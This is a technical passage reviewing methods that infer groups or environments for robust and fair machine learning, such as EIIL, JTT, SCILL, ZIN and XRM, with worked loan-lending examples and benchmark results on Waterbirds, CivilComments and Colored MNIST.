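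Even an adversary limited to simple functions can find mislabelled examples if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose records of reoffending are wrong more often for people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. A linear function of the postcode could easily pick these people out, and the adversary would raise their weights. They are a real group, and may overlap strongly with an ethnic minority, but the higher weights would make the learner fit the errors in their records more closely.

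## How does environment inference choose its groups, and what do they contain?

JTT and the adversary from Lahoti et al. both search for examples with high loss. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL; Creager et al., 2021) instead searches for two groups in which the same prediction corresponds to different outcome rates. For example, a bank's model might give 1,000 applicants an 80% chance of repaying a loan, and about 800 of them might repay, even though nearly everyone in one group repays and hardly anyone in the other does. An invariant learner can then use the two groups to train a new model whose predictions correspond to the same outcome rates in both.

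The two kinds of search often produce the same groups. When there are two possible labels, EIIL's objective is highest when the groups separate the reference model's correct predictions from its errors. The resulting groups tend to contain examples with the same relation between a feature and the label, such as a background that suits the bird, rather than examples that share the feature itself.

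### Making the invariance penalty as large as possible

Invariant learning needs at least two environments. With only one, as *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out, it reduces to ordinary training. With two, the model's representation $\Phi(x)$ has to satisfy what Creager and colleagues call the environment invariance constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,\,e_2]\quad\text{for every value } h$$

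For the bank, $\Phi(x)$ could be a credit score. If the environments were ethnic groups, the constraint would require applicants with the same score to repay equally often in each group. Fairness researchers call this group sufficiency, which means the score is calibrated the same way for every group. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes the purpose of invariant risk minimization as discarding every environment-specific correlation as spurious, so the choice of environments determines which correlations the final model is trained to ignore.

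The constraint is hard to enforce exactly because it requires solving several dependent minimisation problems jointly (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023, *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization*). The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the final classifier at a constant $w=1$ and uses the rescaling penalty described earlier.

Normally the environments are fixed and training changes the model to reduce this penalty. EIIL starts the other way round. It keeps a reference model $\tilde\Phi$ fixed and changes the environments to make the penalty as large as possible. Each training example $i$ gets a probability $q_i(1)$ of belonging to the first environment and $q_i(2)=1-q_i(1)$ of belonging to the second, and the algorithm adjusts these probabilities to solve

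$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{e\in\{1,2\}}\Big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big\|$$

The probabilities start at random values. The algorithm makes 10,000 or 20,000 small adjustments to them, depending on the dataset, then uses them to draw an environment for each example. A new model then trains from scratch on the two environments, with either invariant risk minimization or group DRO.

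The search uses only the reference model's output and the recorded label for each example. Two applicants with the same output and label are interchangeable, whatever their age, ethnicity or values. Such characteristics can affect the split only through the output and the label.

### Why the best split is often the error split

For a model with two labels and a single score $s_i$, the optimum can be worked out by hand. Let $p_i=1/(1+e^{-s_i})$ be the predicted probability that $y_i=1$. With the usual logistic loss, example $i$ contributes

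$$g_i=(p_i-y_i)\,s_i$$

to the gradient. This number is negative when the prediction is correct, because more confidence would lower the loss, and positive when the prediction is wrong. The objective is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\Big|\sum_i q_i(1)\,g_i\Big|+\Big|\sum_i q_i(2)\,g_i\Big|\Big)\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i|g_i|$$

and it reaches the upper limit when all the negative contributions are in one environment and all the positive ones in the other. That is the error split.

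Creager and colleagues reach a similar result with a simplified version of the search. They sort examples into bins by the reference model's score, then choose environments so that the average label within each bin differs as much as possible between environments. Suppose ten of the bank's past borrowers had a score of +2, and 8 of them repaid. Another ten had a score of −2, and 3 of them repaid. If the high-scoring borrowers were divided at random, about 80% would repay in each environment. If the 8 who repaid go into one environment and the 2 who defaulted go into the other, the shares are 100% and 0%, which is the largest possible gap. Sorting by label within each bin is therefore enough to maximize the gap.

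The bins still have to be combined, and this can be done in two ways:

| Assignment | First environment | Second environment | Gap within each bin | Value of EIIL's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone half in each | – | – | 0 | 0.26 |
| By label | 11 who repaid | 9 who defaulted | 1 | 0.26 |
| By error | 15 correct predictions | 5 errors | 1 | 0.62 |

The binned version does not distinguish between the last two rows, and Creager and colleagues note that it has several equally good solutions. The gradient objective favours the error split. But if the reference model makes the same prediction for every example, the two splits are identical, because its errors are exactly the examples with the other label.

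EIIL and JTT can produce the same partition and differ only in how they use it, so EIIL shares JTT's vulnerability to wrong labels.

### When the error split is useful

Proposition 1 in Creager and colleagues' paper describes the ideal case. Let $v$ be a feature with a stable relation to the label $y$, and let $z$ be a spurious one, both with values 0 or 1. If the reference model predicts from $z$ alone, the environments that violate the constraint most are

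$$e_1=\{\text{examples with } y=z\},\qquad e_2=\{\text{examples with } y\neq z\}$$

The proof measures the violation by the average gap between the environments:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid z,e_1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid z,e_2]\,\big|$$

When $z=1$, the label is always 1 in the first environment and always 0 in the second. When $z=0$, the labels are reversed. The gap between environments is 1 in both cases, the largest possible for a binary label. The proposition also holds in reverse. If two environments differ in how often $y$ and $z$ agree, a model that uses only $z$ violates the constraint most. A new model that must satisfy the constraint can't rely on $z$ and should use $v$ instead.

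Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built to test invariant learning, comes close to this ideal. The task is to distinguish the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, then coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the resulting label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. Across the combined training data, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of images and shape for 75%, so an ordinary model learns to rely on colour. In the test data, colour agrees with the label for only 10% of images.

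The two environments that came with the dataset differ only slightly. For a model that uses colour alone, the gap $\Delta$ between them is 0.1, compared with 1 when the images are split by whether their colour agrees with the label. Creager and colleagues discarded the original environments and let EIIL infer new ones. Test accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 65.5% with the original environments and 13.8% after ordinary training. The 2.9-point gain over the original environments is about the size of the variation between runs. A model trained on grey images, and so unable to use colour, scored 72.6%.

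High test accuracy alone was a poor guide to what the methods had learned. In the same experiments, Learning from Failure at its default setting reached 90.0% on the test data, more than the 75% that a shape-based model could reach given the flipped labels. It scored only 15.0% on the training data because it had learned the colour rule in reverse.

Jo and colleagues cite Colored MNIST as a benchmark with built-in label noise, but the noise doesn't distort this split. Colour was assigned to match the label after flipping, so 25% of labels are wrong in both environments. If colour had instead followed the digit's true class, flipping a label would usually have made it disagree with the colour. About 65% of the images in the second environment would then be mislabelled, compared with 6% in the first. Shape would predict the recorded label much less often in the second environment, so an invariant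 learner would treat shape as unreliable too.

### What the environments contained

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | EIIL | Groups supplied by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | – |

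On Waterbirds, one inferred environment consists mostly of birds on matching backgrounds, and the other mostly of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. If "mostly" means more than half, this separates the mismatched birds better than JTT did, since they made up 46% of JTT's error set. Mismatched birds are so rare that adding just 6% of the matching images to their environment would make them a minority there. The mismatched environment combines two kinds of bird and two kinds of background, and its members share only the failure of the usual association between them, so it isn't a group in the everyday sense.

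The environments that EIIL inferred on CivilComments contained no information about identity, although the result looks like evidence that EIIL can help people whom a toxicity filter treats badly. Creager and colleagues chose the reference model by its effect on worst-group accuracy in labelled validation data, and that model made the same prediction for every comment. It was therefore wrong on every comment with the other label, so the two environments were the toxic comments and the non-toxic comments. In *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2023), Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues ran group DRO with class labels as the groups and got a worst-group accuracy of 66.6%, almost the same as EIIL's.

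Adult-Confounded is the only one of the four datasets that directly involves protected characteristics of people. It is a modified version of the Adult income data, which come from the 1994 US census. Creager and colleagues divided people into four subgroups by sex and by whether they were Black, then resampled the data so that subgroup membership almost determined the label:

| Subgroup | High income in Adult | In Adult-Confounded, training | In Adult-Confounded, test |
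|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men | 31% | 94% | 6% |
| Non-Black women | 11% | 6% | 94% |
| Black men | 19% | 94% | 6% |
| Black women | 6% | 6% | 94% |

EIIL scores 78.8% on the reversed test data, compared with 61.3% for Lahoti and colleagues' method and 31.1% for ordinary training. So EIIL can stop a model from relying on a protected characteristic when that characteristic is by far the strongest shortcut in the data. Real correlations are seldom so strong, as the first column shows. Race also has no separate role in the modified data, because Black and non-Black people of the same sex are equally likely to have high incomes.

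EIIL should group people here by the combination of sex and income, not by sex alone. If the reference model used only sex, the smaller environment would contain the 6% of men with low incomes and the 6% of women with high incomes. Because it would take the same share of every subgroup, its enrichment for women, for Black people and for Black women would be exactly 1, as in a random draw. Sex would distinguish the environments only in combination with the label, since everyone with a high income would be a woman in the smaller environment and a man in the larger one. An auditor who compared the environments with a list of protected groups would find no match, even though the reference model used only sex.

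Creager and colleagues also checked that the inferred environments matter. Training with random environments gave a test accuracy of 17.6%. Training with EIIL's environments but no invariance penalty gave 69.2%, because weighting the two environments equally gives people in the smaller one more weight. The complete method scored 79.8% on the test data but only 68.7% on the training data, which suggests that it overcorrected and leaned slightly towards the reversed relation between sex and income. The choice of settings may have encouraged this, because each method used the best of 20 tries on the test distribution.

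### A better reference model can give worse groups

Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST to control which feature the reference model learned. When more than 20% of the labels were flipped, colour was clearly the better predictor, and EIIL matched or beat invariant risk minimization with the original environments. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than invariant risk minimization but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, EIIL failed, while ordinary training worked well.

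The reason is clearest when 5% of the labels are wrong. Shape is then right for 95% of training images and colour for 85%, so the reference model learns shape. Its errors are exactly the mislabelled images, which the error split puts in a separate environment. Shape predicts the recorded label perfectly in one environment and is always wrong in the other, while colour is right 85% of the time in both. An invariant learner therefore treats colour as the stable feature and shape as the spurious one. When Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with one that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

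On Waterbirds, EIIL worked best with a reference model trained for a single pass over the data. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks learn easy features such as the background first, so more training weakens the signal. A developer who doesn't know the spurious feature will struggle to know when to stop training. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, compared reference models after 100 and 500 training steps on Waterbirds. EIIL had slightly higher validation accuracy with the 500-step model, 95.8% against 94.7%, but did much worse on the test data. Choosing by validation accuracy would therefore select the worse model, because the validation set had the same mix of groups as the training data.

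Huang and colleagues used validation data of this kind for all their comparisons, and the large gain that Creager and colleagues had reported on Waterbirds disappeared. EIIL's accuracy on waterbirds on land was 68.6%, compared with 72.8% for ordinary training, though EIIL's accuracy varied widely between runs. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like MultiNLI, EIIL scored 51.7% on the pairs where a common shortcut gives the wrong answer, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training.

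Creager (2023) accepts in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, that EIIL offers no "free lunch". The method replaces the assumption that people can supply suitable environments with the assumption that the reference model fails in the way the developer cares about. This is a demanding condition for fairness. If a hiring model treats an ethnic minority badly but relies mainly on the layout of a CV, the inferred groups will probably reflect layout rather than ethnicity.

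### Unequal labels and a second shortcut

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) sets out two conditions that inferred groups must meet before invariance across them can remove spurious features, and EIIL's groups can violate both.

The label balance criterion requires the labels to occur in the same proportions in every group $g$:

$$\frac{P(Y=y\mid g)}{P(Y=y'\mid g)}=\frac{P(Y=y\mid g')}{P(Y=y'\mid g')}$$

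The ratio of the first label to the second was 2.87 in one of the groups that EIIL inferred on MultiNLI and 0.17 in the other. An imbalance this large makes even good evidence look unstable. Suppose some wording is a sound clue, three times as likely under the first label as under the second. If we consider only these two labels, the probability of the first label given the clue is 90% in one group and 34% in the other. Because of this difference, the invariance constraint pushes the model to discard the clue, even though the wording is equally informative in both groups.

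Chen and colleagues' other condition, falsity exposure, is that no spurious feature may predict the label equally well in all groups. Formally, let $h(X_{sp})$ be any quantity computed from the spurious features. If $P(Y\mid h(X_{sp}),g)$ is the same for every group, then $h(X_{sp})$ must carry no information about the label at all:

$$P(Y\mid h(X_{sp}))=P(Y)$$

EIIL can fail this condition when the data contain two shortcuts. Chen and colleagues made a version of Colored MNIST in which colour agrees with the label for 90% of images and the position of a small black patch agrees for 70%. Colour dominates the reference model's predictions, so EIIL separates the images by whether colour agrees with the label. The patch was added independently of the colour, so it agrees with the label for 70% of images in both groups. An invariant learner keeps using the patch because its relationship to the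 label is the same in both groups.

Something similar could easily happen with people. If a model relies strongly on sex and more weakly on ethnicity, a split into two environments may reveal the reliance on sex but not on ethnicity. A new model trained on those environments would then appear invariant while still treating ethnic groups differently.

Their remedy, SCILL, forms its groups from the reference model's predictions without using errors. It sorts the examples by predicted probability and keeps cutting groups in half until the prediction is no longer clearly related to the label within any group, which gave nine groups on the dataset with patches. It then corrects the label balance by giving an example with label $y$ in group $g$ the weight

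$$w^g(y)=\frac{P(Y=y)}{P(Y=y\mid g)}$$

Chen and colleagues prove that this removes the spurious features if the reference model uses only those features and if the spurious and useful features are independent given the label. The second assumption may often fail for people, because their sex, occupation and education are related.

| Test accuracy, settings chosen without test data | Ordinary training | EIIL | SCILL |
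|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST with patches | 50.6% | 50.6–51.4% | 59.8–62.5% |
| HANS | 64.9% | 63.2–65.6% | 68.6–69.7% |

The ranges cover four different invariance penalties. HANS is a collection of sentence pairs in which word overlap, a shortcut that works on MultiNLI, no longer predicts the answer. Both parts of SCILL seem necessary. Chen and colleagues found that rebalancing the labels in EIIL's groups did not improve accuracy on HANS, which was 63.9%, and that SCILL without rebalancing reached only 64.3%.

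SCILL's groups also differ greatly from EIIL's in what they contain. If the reference model used only sex, EIIL would separate the people for whom sex predicts income from those for whom it doesn't. SCILL would group people with the same prediction, putting men in one group and women in the other. The same data and reference model could therefore yield a partition that matches a protected characteristic perfectly or not at all, depending on which groups the training method requires.

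### Later methods and what their groups contain

Huang and colleagues' own method depends less on an unfinished reference model. It trains a network with several outputs and assigns each example to the output that predicts its label best, while penalising any association between environment and label. Without the penalty, the labels alone determined the environments, and accuracy on a version of Adult-Confounded with the correlation reversed fell from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the same as with ordinary training.

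Pezeshki and colleagues wanted to avoid human group labels even when choosing settings. On Waterbirds, they found that the worst-group accuracy of earlier discovery methods could fall from 79% to 68% if the reference model stopped training at the wrong time. Their method, XRM, trains two networks on different halves of the data. When a network is confidently wrong about an example from the other half, XRM often replaces the example's label with the wrong prediction, which pushes both networks further towards the shortcut. After training, an example goes into the minority environment if either network gets its original label wrong.

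With these environments, group DRO reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 72.2% on CivilComments, compared with 86.5% and 73.8% with groups supplied by people. Using class labels alone as groups gave only 66.6% on CivilComments, so XRM's groups probably contained more than the label. But a network's mistakes on examples it hasn't trained on can also be a sign of wrong labels. Pezeshki and colleagues mention another method that uses confident mistakes of this kind to detect noisy labels.

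Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, judged discovered groups by their precision and recall as well as by the final model's accuracy. Their method compares the training data with a second dataset that has a somewhat different mix of groups. It looks for an attribute that predicts the label well in the training data but relates to it differently in the second dataset. If both datasets had the same mix, this difference would vanish, leaving little to distinguish a spurious attribute from a useful one. Han and Zou report higher precision and recall than earlier methods. They also found that some apparent mistakes were sensible, because the method had grouped images with similar content that human annotators had separated.

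*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests whether environments can be predicted from the input features, and requires the most informative feature to provide at least 0.05 nats of information about the environment. This may be sensible for environments built from the features, such as batches of sensor readings, but it would reject the ideal split of Colored MNIST, because neither colour nor shape alone reveals whether an image's colour agrees with its label. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns each recorded trajectory of a physical system to the environment that lets the model fit the data best, rather than searching for the worst split. It does not need to know how many environments there are. Groups found this way are more likely to share an underlying process, though here the process is physical, not social.

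*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) provides the most direct comparison with known groups. It examines SpRAy, which clusters images by the regions that influenced a model's predictions. Precision for the minority groups was often poor and fell as low as 20%, so at worst four in five images assigned to a minority group did not belong to it. The groups became less accurate as the spurious feature became more complex, and training methods usually corrected the model less well with these groups than with the true ones.

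## Can the right partition be found from the data alone?

A better algorithm than SpRAy might put fewer images in the wrong group, but no algorithm can always find the right partition from the data alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that features and labels alone don't determine which features are invariant across environments. The same dataset can fit two situations that need different partitions. Choosing between them requires other information, which in practice has often come from a person who already knew which groups mattered.

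### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a bank has 10,000 loan records, 5,000 from each of two cities, but no longer knows which record came from which city. Half the borrowers repaid. Each record has two yes-or-no features, A and B, and each feature matches the label (repaid or not) 80% of the time. Given the label, the two features are independent.

In the first world, A matches the label 80% of the time in both cities, while B matches 90% of the time in one city and 70% in the other. In the second world, A and B swap roles.

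| | Both match | Only A matches | Only B matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world, city 1 (A 80%, B 90%) | 3,600 | 400 | 900 | 100 |
| First world, city 2 (A 80%, B 70%) | 2,800 | 1,200 | 700 | 300 |
| Second world, city 1 (A 90%, B 80%) | 3,600 | 900 | 400 | 100 |
| Second world, city 2 (A 70%, B 80%) | 2,800 | 700 | 1,200 | 300 |
| **Both cities together, either world** | 6,400 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 400 |

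A model should rely on A in the first world and on B in the second. But an algorithm that receives only the pooled records has only the last row to work with, which is the same in both worlds, so it must produce the same partition in both. If B varies between the partition's groups and A doesn't, the partition is right in the first world and wrong in the second. More records wouldn't help, because they would only make the last row more precise.

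EIIL would probably discard both features. The best reference model gives A and B equal weight, so it predicts both labels with equal probability when they disagree, and the 3,200 records where this happens have no effect on EIIL's objective. EIIL would separate the 6,400 records where both features match the label from the 400 where neither does, and divide the rest arbitrarily. If the rest split evenly, A and B would each match the label 90% of the time in one group and 40% in the other, so both would look unstable.

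In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) use the same percentages in an example about graphs, which can represent molecules. They prove that any learning algorithm must fail in at least one of the two worlds.

Lin and colleagues tested a similar pair of worlds using two image datasets, Colored MNIST and MCOLOR. In MCOLOR, they made colour the stable feature and shape the spurious one, but kept the pooled relations between shape, colour and label the same as in Colored MNIST.

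| Test accuracy | Colored MNIST (shape is stable) | MCOLOR (colour is stable) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only the method given the true environments did well on both datasets. EIIL trains the final model to avoid whatever feature the reference model relied on, and on MCOLOR that was the feature the final model should have used. EIIL's good result on Colored MNIST is therefore not evidence that it can detect which feature is spurious.

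### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues define the invariant features $X_v$ as the direct causes of the label $Y$. Their theorem states that for any pooled dataset with spurious features $X_s$, another process could have produced the same data with different invariant features. The proof rests on the fact that a joint probability can be factored in more than one order:

$$P(X_v)\,P(Y\mid X_v)\,P(X_s\mid Y,X_v)\;=\;P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)$$

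The left side describes a world in which $X_v$ produces the label and the spurious features follow. The right side describes one in which $X_s$ produces the label. Both sides equal $P(X_v,X_s,Y)$, so both worlds generate the same data.

One of the theorem's two worlds can still be more believable than the other. We know that a lake doesn't turn a landbird into a waterbird, and a method can use that knowledge. Lin and colleagues object that existing methods rely on such assumptions without stating them. Common sense helps less with data about people. Pooled loan records can't show whether a borrower's neighbourhood affects repayment directly, for example through local job losses, or mainly stands in for ethnicity.

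Chen, Bian and colleagues propose removing the ambiguity by assuming that one feature is more strongly linked to the label than the other in every environment. This excludes the loan example, where B is stronger than A in one city and weaker in the other. They write that the assumption also resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but it does not appear to. Colour is the stronger feature in every training environment of both Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, so the assumption holds in both and can't be used to tell which feature is spurious. Their method also needs an assistant model that tends to pick up the spurious feature, and this requirement seems to resolve the ambiguity.

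### Adding time or place

Lin and colleagues' own remedy, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which somebody collected each example. A function $\rho(Z)$ assigns the examples to $K$ environments. ZIN then trains the partition and the model against each other:

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\Big]$$

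Here $R$ is the loss on all the data and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the loss in environment $k$. The features $\Phi$ feed one shared classifier $\omega$, and the bracket measures how much a separate classifier $\omega_k$ would reduce the loss in environment $k$. A large reduction means that the features relate to the label differently in that environment. The partition is chosen to make these reductions large, while the model is trained to use features that keep them small under any partition.

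ZIN identifies the invariant features if $Z$ meets two conditions. Let $H(Y\mid X)$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains when we know $X$. The first condition is that $Z$ must add nothing about the label once we know the invariant features:

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho$$

The second is that each spurious feature $X_s^k$ must have a relation to the label that changes somewhere along $Z$. For some $\rho$ and some constant $C>0$,

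$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C$$

If the bank recovered the city of each loan, both conditions would hold. In the first world, A leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about repayment whether or not the bank knows the city. B also leaves 0.722 bits on its own, but only 0.675 when the bank knows the city. In the second world the figures for A and B are swapped, so the bank can use the city to tell which feature is stable.

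Lin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are sufficient, given some technical assumptions, and necessary. ZIN discards a useful feature if the first condition fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails. They also show why the features and the label can't serve as $Z$. If the partition can depend on the label, it can reveal the label completely, and then even the best feature appears to leave out information. EIIL gives every example its own weight, which amounts to using the row number as $Z$, so it violates the first condition.

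The simulations match the theory. In one, a spurious relation varied along one map coordinate but not the other. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.2% with the informative coordinate as $Z$, 16.8% with the other coordinate, and 58.9% with the features and label.

Choosing $Z$ still takes human judgment. Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict land cover from satellite data for places outside Africa, then tested it on Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 62.5% with climate as $Z$, 64.8% with EIIL and 66.1% with location as $Z$. In their view, climate gave a weaker result because it helps to predict land cover, which breaks the first condition.

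The judgment is harder when the data describe people. Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on a version of CelebA where the task was to detect smiling and gender was the spurious feature. They gave it up to seven other attributes, including youth, eyeglasses and high cheekbones. Worst accuracy rose from 47.6% with one attribute to 67.3% with all seven, compared with 75.0% for invariant risk minimization with gender labels. But high cheekbones may partly be an effect of smiling, which would violate the first condition. Several of the attributes probably also correlate with gender, so they may have indirectly supplied part of the missing group label. Lin and colleagues advise against using demographic or sensitive information as $Z$, but a postcode or a first name can reveal much of the same information.

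Chen, Bian and colleagues object that nobody can verify ZIN's conditions without further assumptions. The first condition refers to the invariant features, which the method is supposed to find.

### When nothing varies

Even complete knowledge of the environments is useless if the spurious relation is the same in all of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove this for a simplified model with normally distributed features. If the environments do differ, the number of examples needed per environment grows as

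$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, $k$ the number of invariant ones, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments and $\gamma$ the size of the difference between them. Halving the difference quadruples the data required. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee also needs at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions, unless the spurious variation has some simpler structure. This may help to explain why a split into two environments can expose one shortcut and leave a second one hidden.

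Discrimination can be uniform across places and times. If a company's managers have marked down applicants from one ethnic group equally in every office and every year, splitting the data by office or year will not reveal it. The pattern would look like a stable fact about the applicants, so an invariant learner would not remove it. To detect it, an auditor would need either data on applicants' ethnicity or better evidence of how well they could do the job.

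### Group labels return in validation

Like JTT, most methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings. Developers train many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a validation set held back from training. Liu and colleagues compared choosing the version with the best worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, with choosing the one with the best average accuracy, which doesn't.

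| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

JTT's worst-group accuracy falls by 24 points on Waterbirds and by half on CelebA when it is tuned for average accuracy. This tuning typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights, both of which make it easier for a network to memorise the exceptions. Pezeshki and colleagues report that without group labels at any stage, JTT's worst-group accuracy averages 58.9% over the four usual benchmarks, which is lower than the 63.9% for ordinary training under the same restriction.

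A small number of labels can be enough. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, 119 images, and JTT still reached 86.9%. With half as many images, it reached 76.0%. Somebody can label 119 backgrounds in a few minutes, but only after realising that backgrounds matter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult in real applications.

Published comparisons can rely on group labels to select models, which is easy to overlook. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the final version of every method by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that train without group labels. This is meant to compare the methods on equal terms, but the results don't show how they would do if nobody knew the groups. *Change is Hard* (2023) uses worst-class accuracy instead when the spurious attribute is unknown.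 This can catch a model that does badly on a rare label, but if 95% of waterbirds in the validation set are on water, a model can fail on every waterbird on land and still score 95% for the class.

True group labels don't guarantee a good choice of model and settings either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used validation sets in which the spurious correlation was as strong as in training, and found that they had too few minority examples to select models and settings reliably. Many earlier evaluations avoided this problem by using validation sets with plenty of minority examples.

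### What replaces the labels

Several newer methods choose their settings without group labels. Each replaces the labels with an assumption about how the spurious feature differs from the useful one.

| Worst-group accuracy | What guides the choice of settings | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Average accuracy | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| XRM with group DRO | How many labels the two networks changed | 88.1% | 89.1% |
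| uLA | Groups from a simple model's predictions | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| EVaLS | Environments inferred by EIIL | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| Group DRO | True group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Pezeshki and colleagues choose XRM's settings by keeping the pair of networks that has changed the most labels by the end of training. They assume that these changes reflect reliance on a shortcut. This works if the spurious feature is easier to learn than the useful one. They tested the assumption on four versions of Colored MNIST. When shape, the harder feature, was stable, XRM scored 71% and 82%, compared with 37% and 67% for ordinary training. When colour was stable, XRM scored only 40% and 57%, compared with 75% and 85% for ordinary training. They acknowledge that a developer can't tell from the training data which case applies. In lending, a simple feature such as a record of missed payments might be legitimate,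 and XRM could teach the model to ignore it.

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, instead build validation groups from the predictions of a deliberately limited model. For most datasets, they first train a network on images without labels, then add a simple linear classifier. Each validation example goes into a group according to its true label and this classifier's prediction. With $K$ labels there are $K^2$ groups $S_{y,\hat y}$, and the method, uLA, keeps the settings with the best average accuracy across them:

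$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\hat y}\text{accuracy on }S_{y,\hat y}$$

When a dataset has few possible labels, as Waterbirds and CelebA do, the score is the lowest group accuracy instead of the average. A waterbird that the simple classifier calls a landbird is probably on land, so the group of these mistakes can stand in for the real group of waterbirds on land. But if the classifier makes no mistakes, those groups are empty and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy. On a set of altered photographs, the score had a correlation of 0.82 with the true group-balanced test accuracy, compared with 0.69 when the classifier had been trained on labels from the start.

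*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) presents EVaLS, which starts from an ordinarily trained model and splits the validation data into two parts. From the first part, it takes the $k$ examples with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss in each class, and retrains the model's last layer on them. This mixture should be fairly balanced, because high-loss examples should come mostly from minority groups and low-loss examples from majority groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that suitable cut-offs exist under certain conditions, for instance if the model's scores vary more within the minority than within the majority. The proof doesn't give the cut-offs, so EVaLS uses the second part of the data to choose $k$. EIIL divides this part into two environments, EVaLS divides each of those by label, and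 the developer keeps the setting whose lowest accuracy across the resulting environments is highest.

The inferred environments help only if the minority's share differs between them. Ghaznavi and colleagues found an average difference of 28.7 percentage points on datasets with spurious correlations, but a difference of 0.8 points in the minority class of CivilComments. They therefore treat CivilComments as outside the method's scope and report no EVaLS result for it. Of the datasets they tested, CivilComments is the one whose groups are defined by mentions of ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, so the method is least useful where the groups are closest to those the law protects.

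Ghaznavi and colleagues say that their results are consistent with Lin and colleagues' theorem, because EVaLS doesn't identify spurious features from data alone. It reduces a trained model's reliance on whatever features the model has learned to use. EVaLS assumes that these were the wrong features to rely on, and EIIL makes the same assumption about its reference model.

More recent methods make other assumptions. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) blurs each training image and groups the images in each class by whether the model's prediction changes. This needs no group labels at any stage, but somebody has to choose the blur. For Waterbirds, the blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, enough to remove fine detail while keeping colours and coarse shapes. That suits Waterbirds, where the bird's details matter and the background is a broad patch of blue or green, but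 it would work poorly for groups that differ in fine detail. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) chooses settings by the worst accuracy among its own inferred groups, so errors in those groups can affect both training and the choice of settings. Jo and colleagues also tested their optimal transport method without group labels and concluded that it can work well if the validation data have a mix of groups similar to the test data, which again depends on how somebody assembled the validation set.

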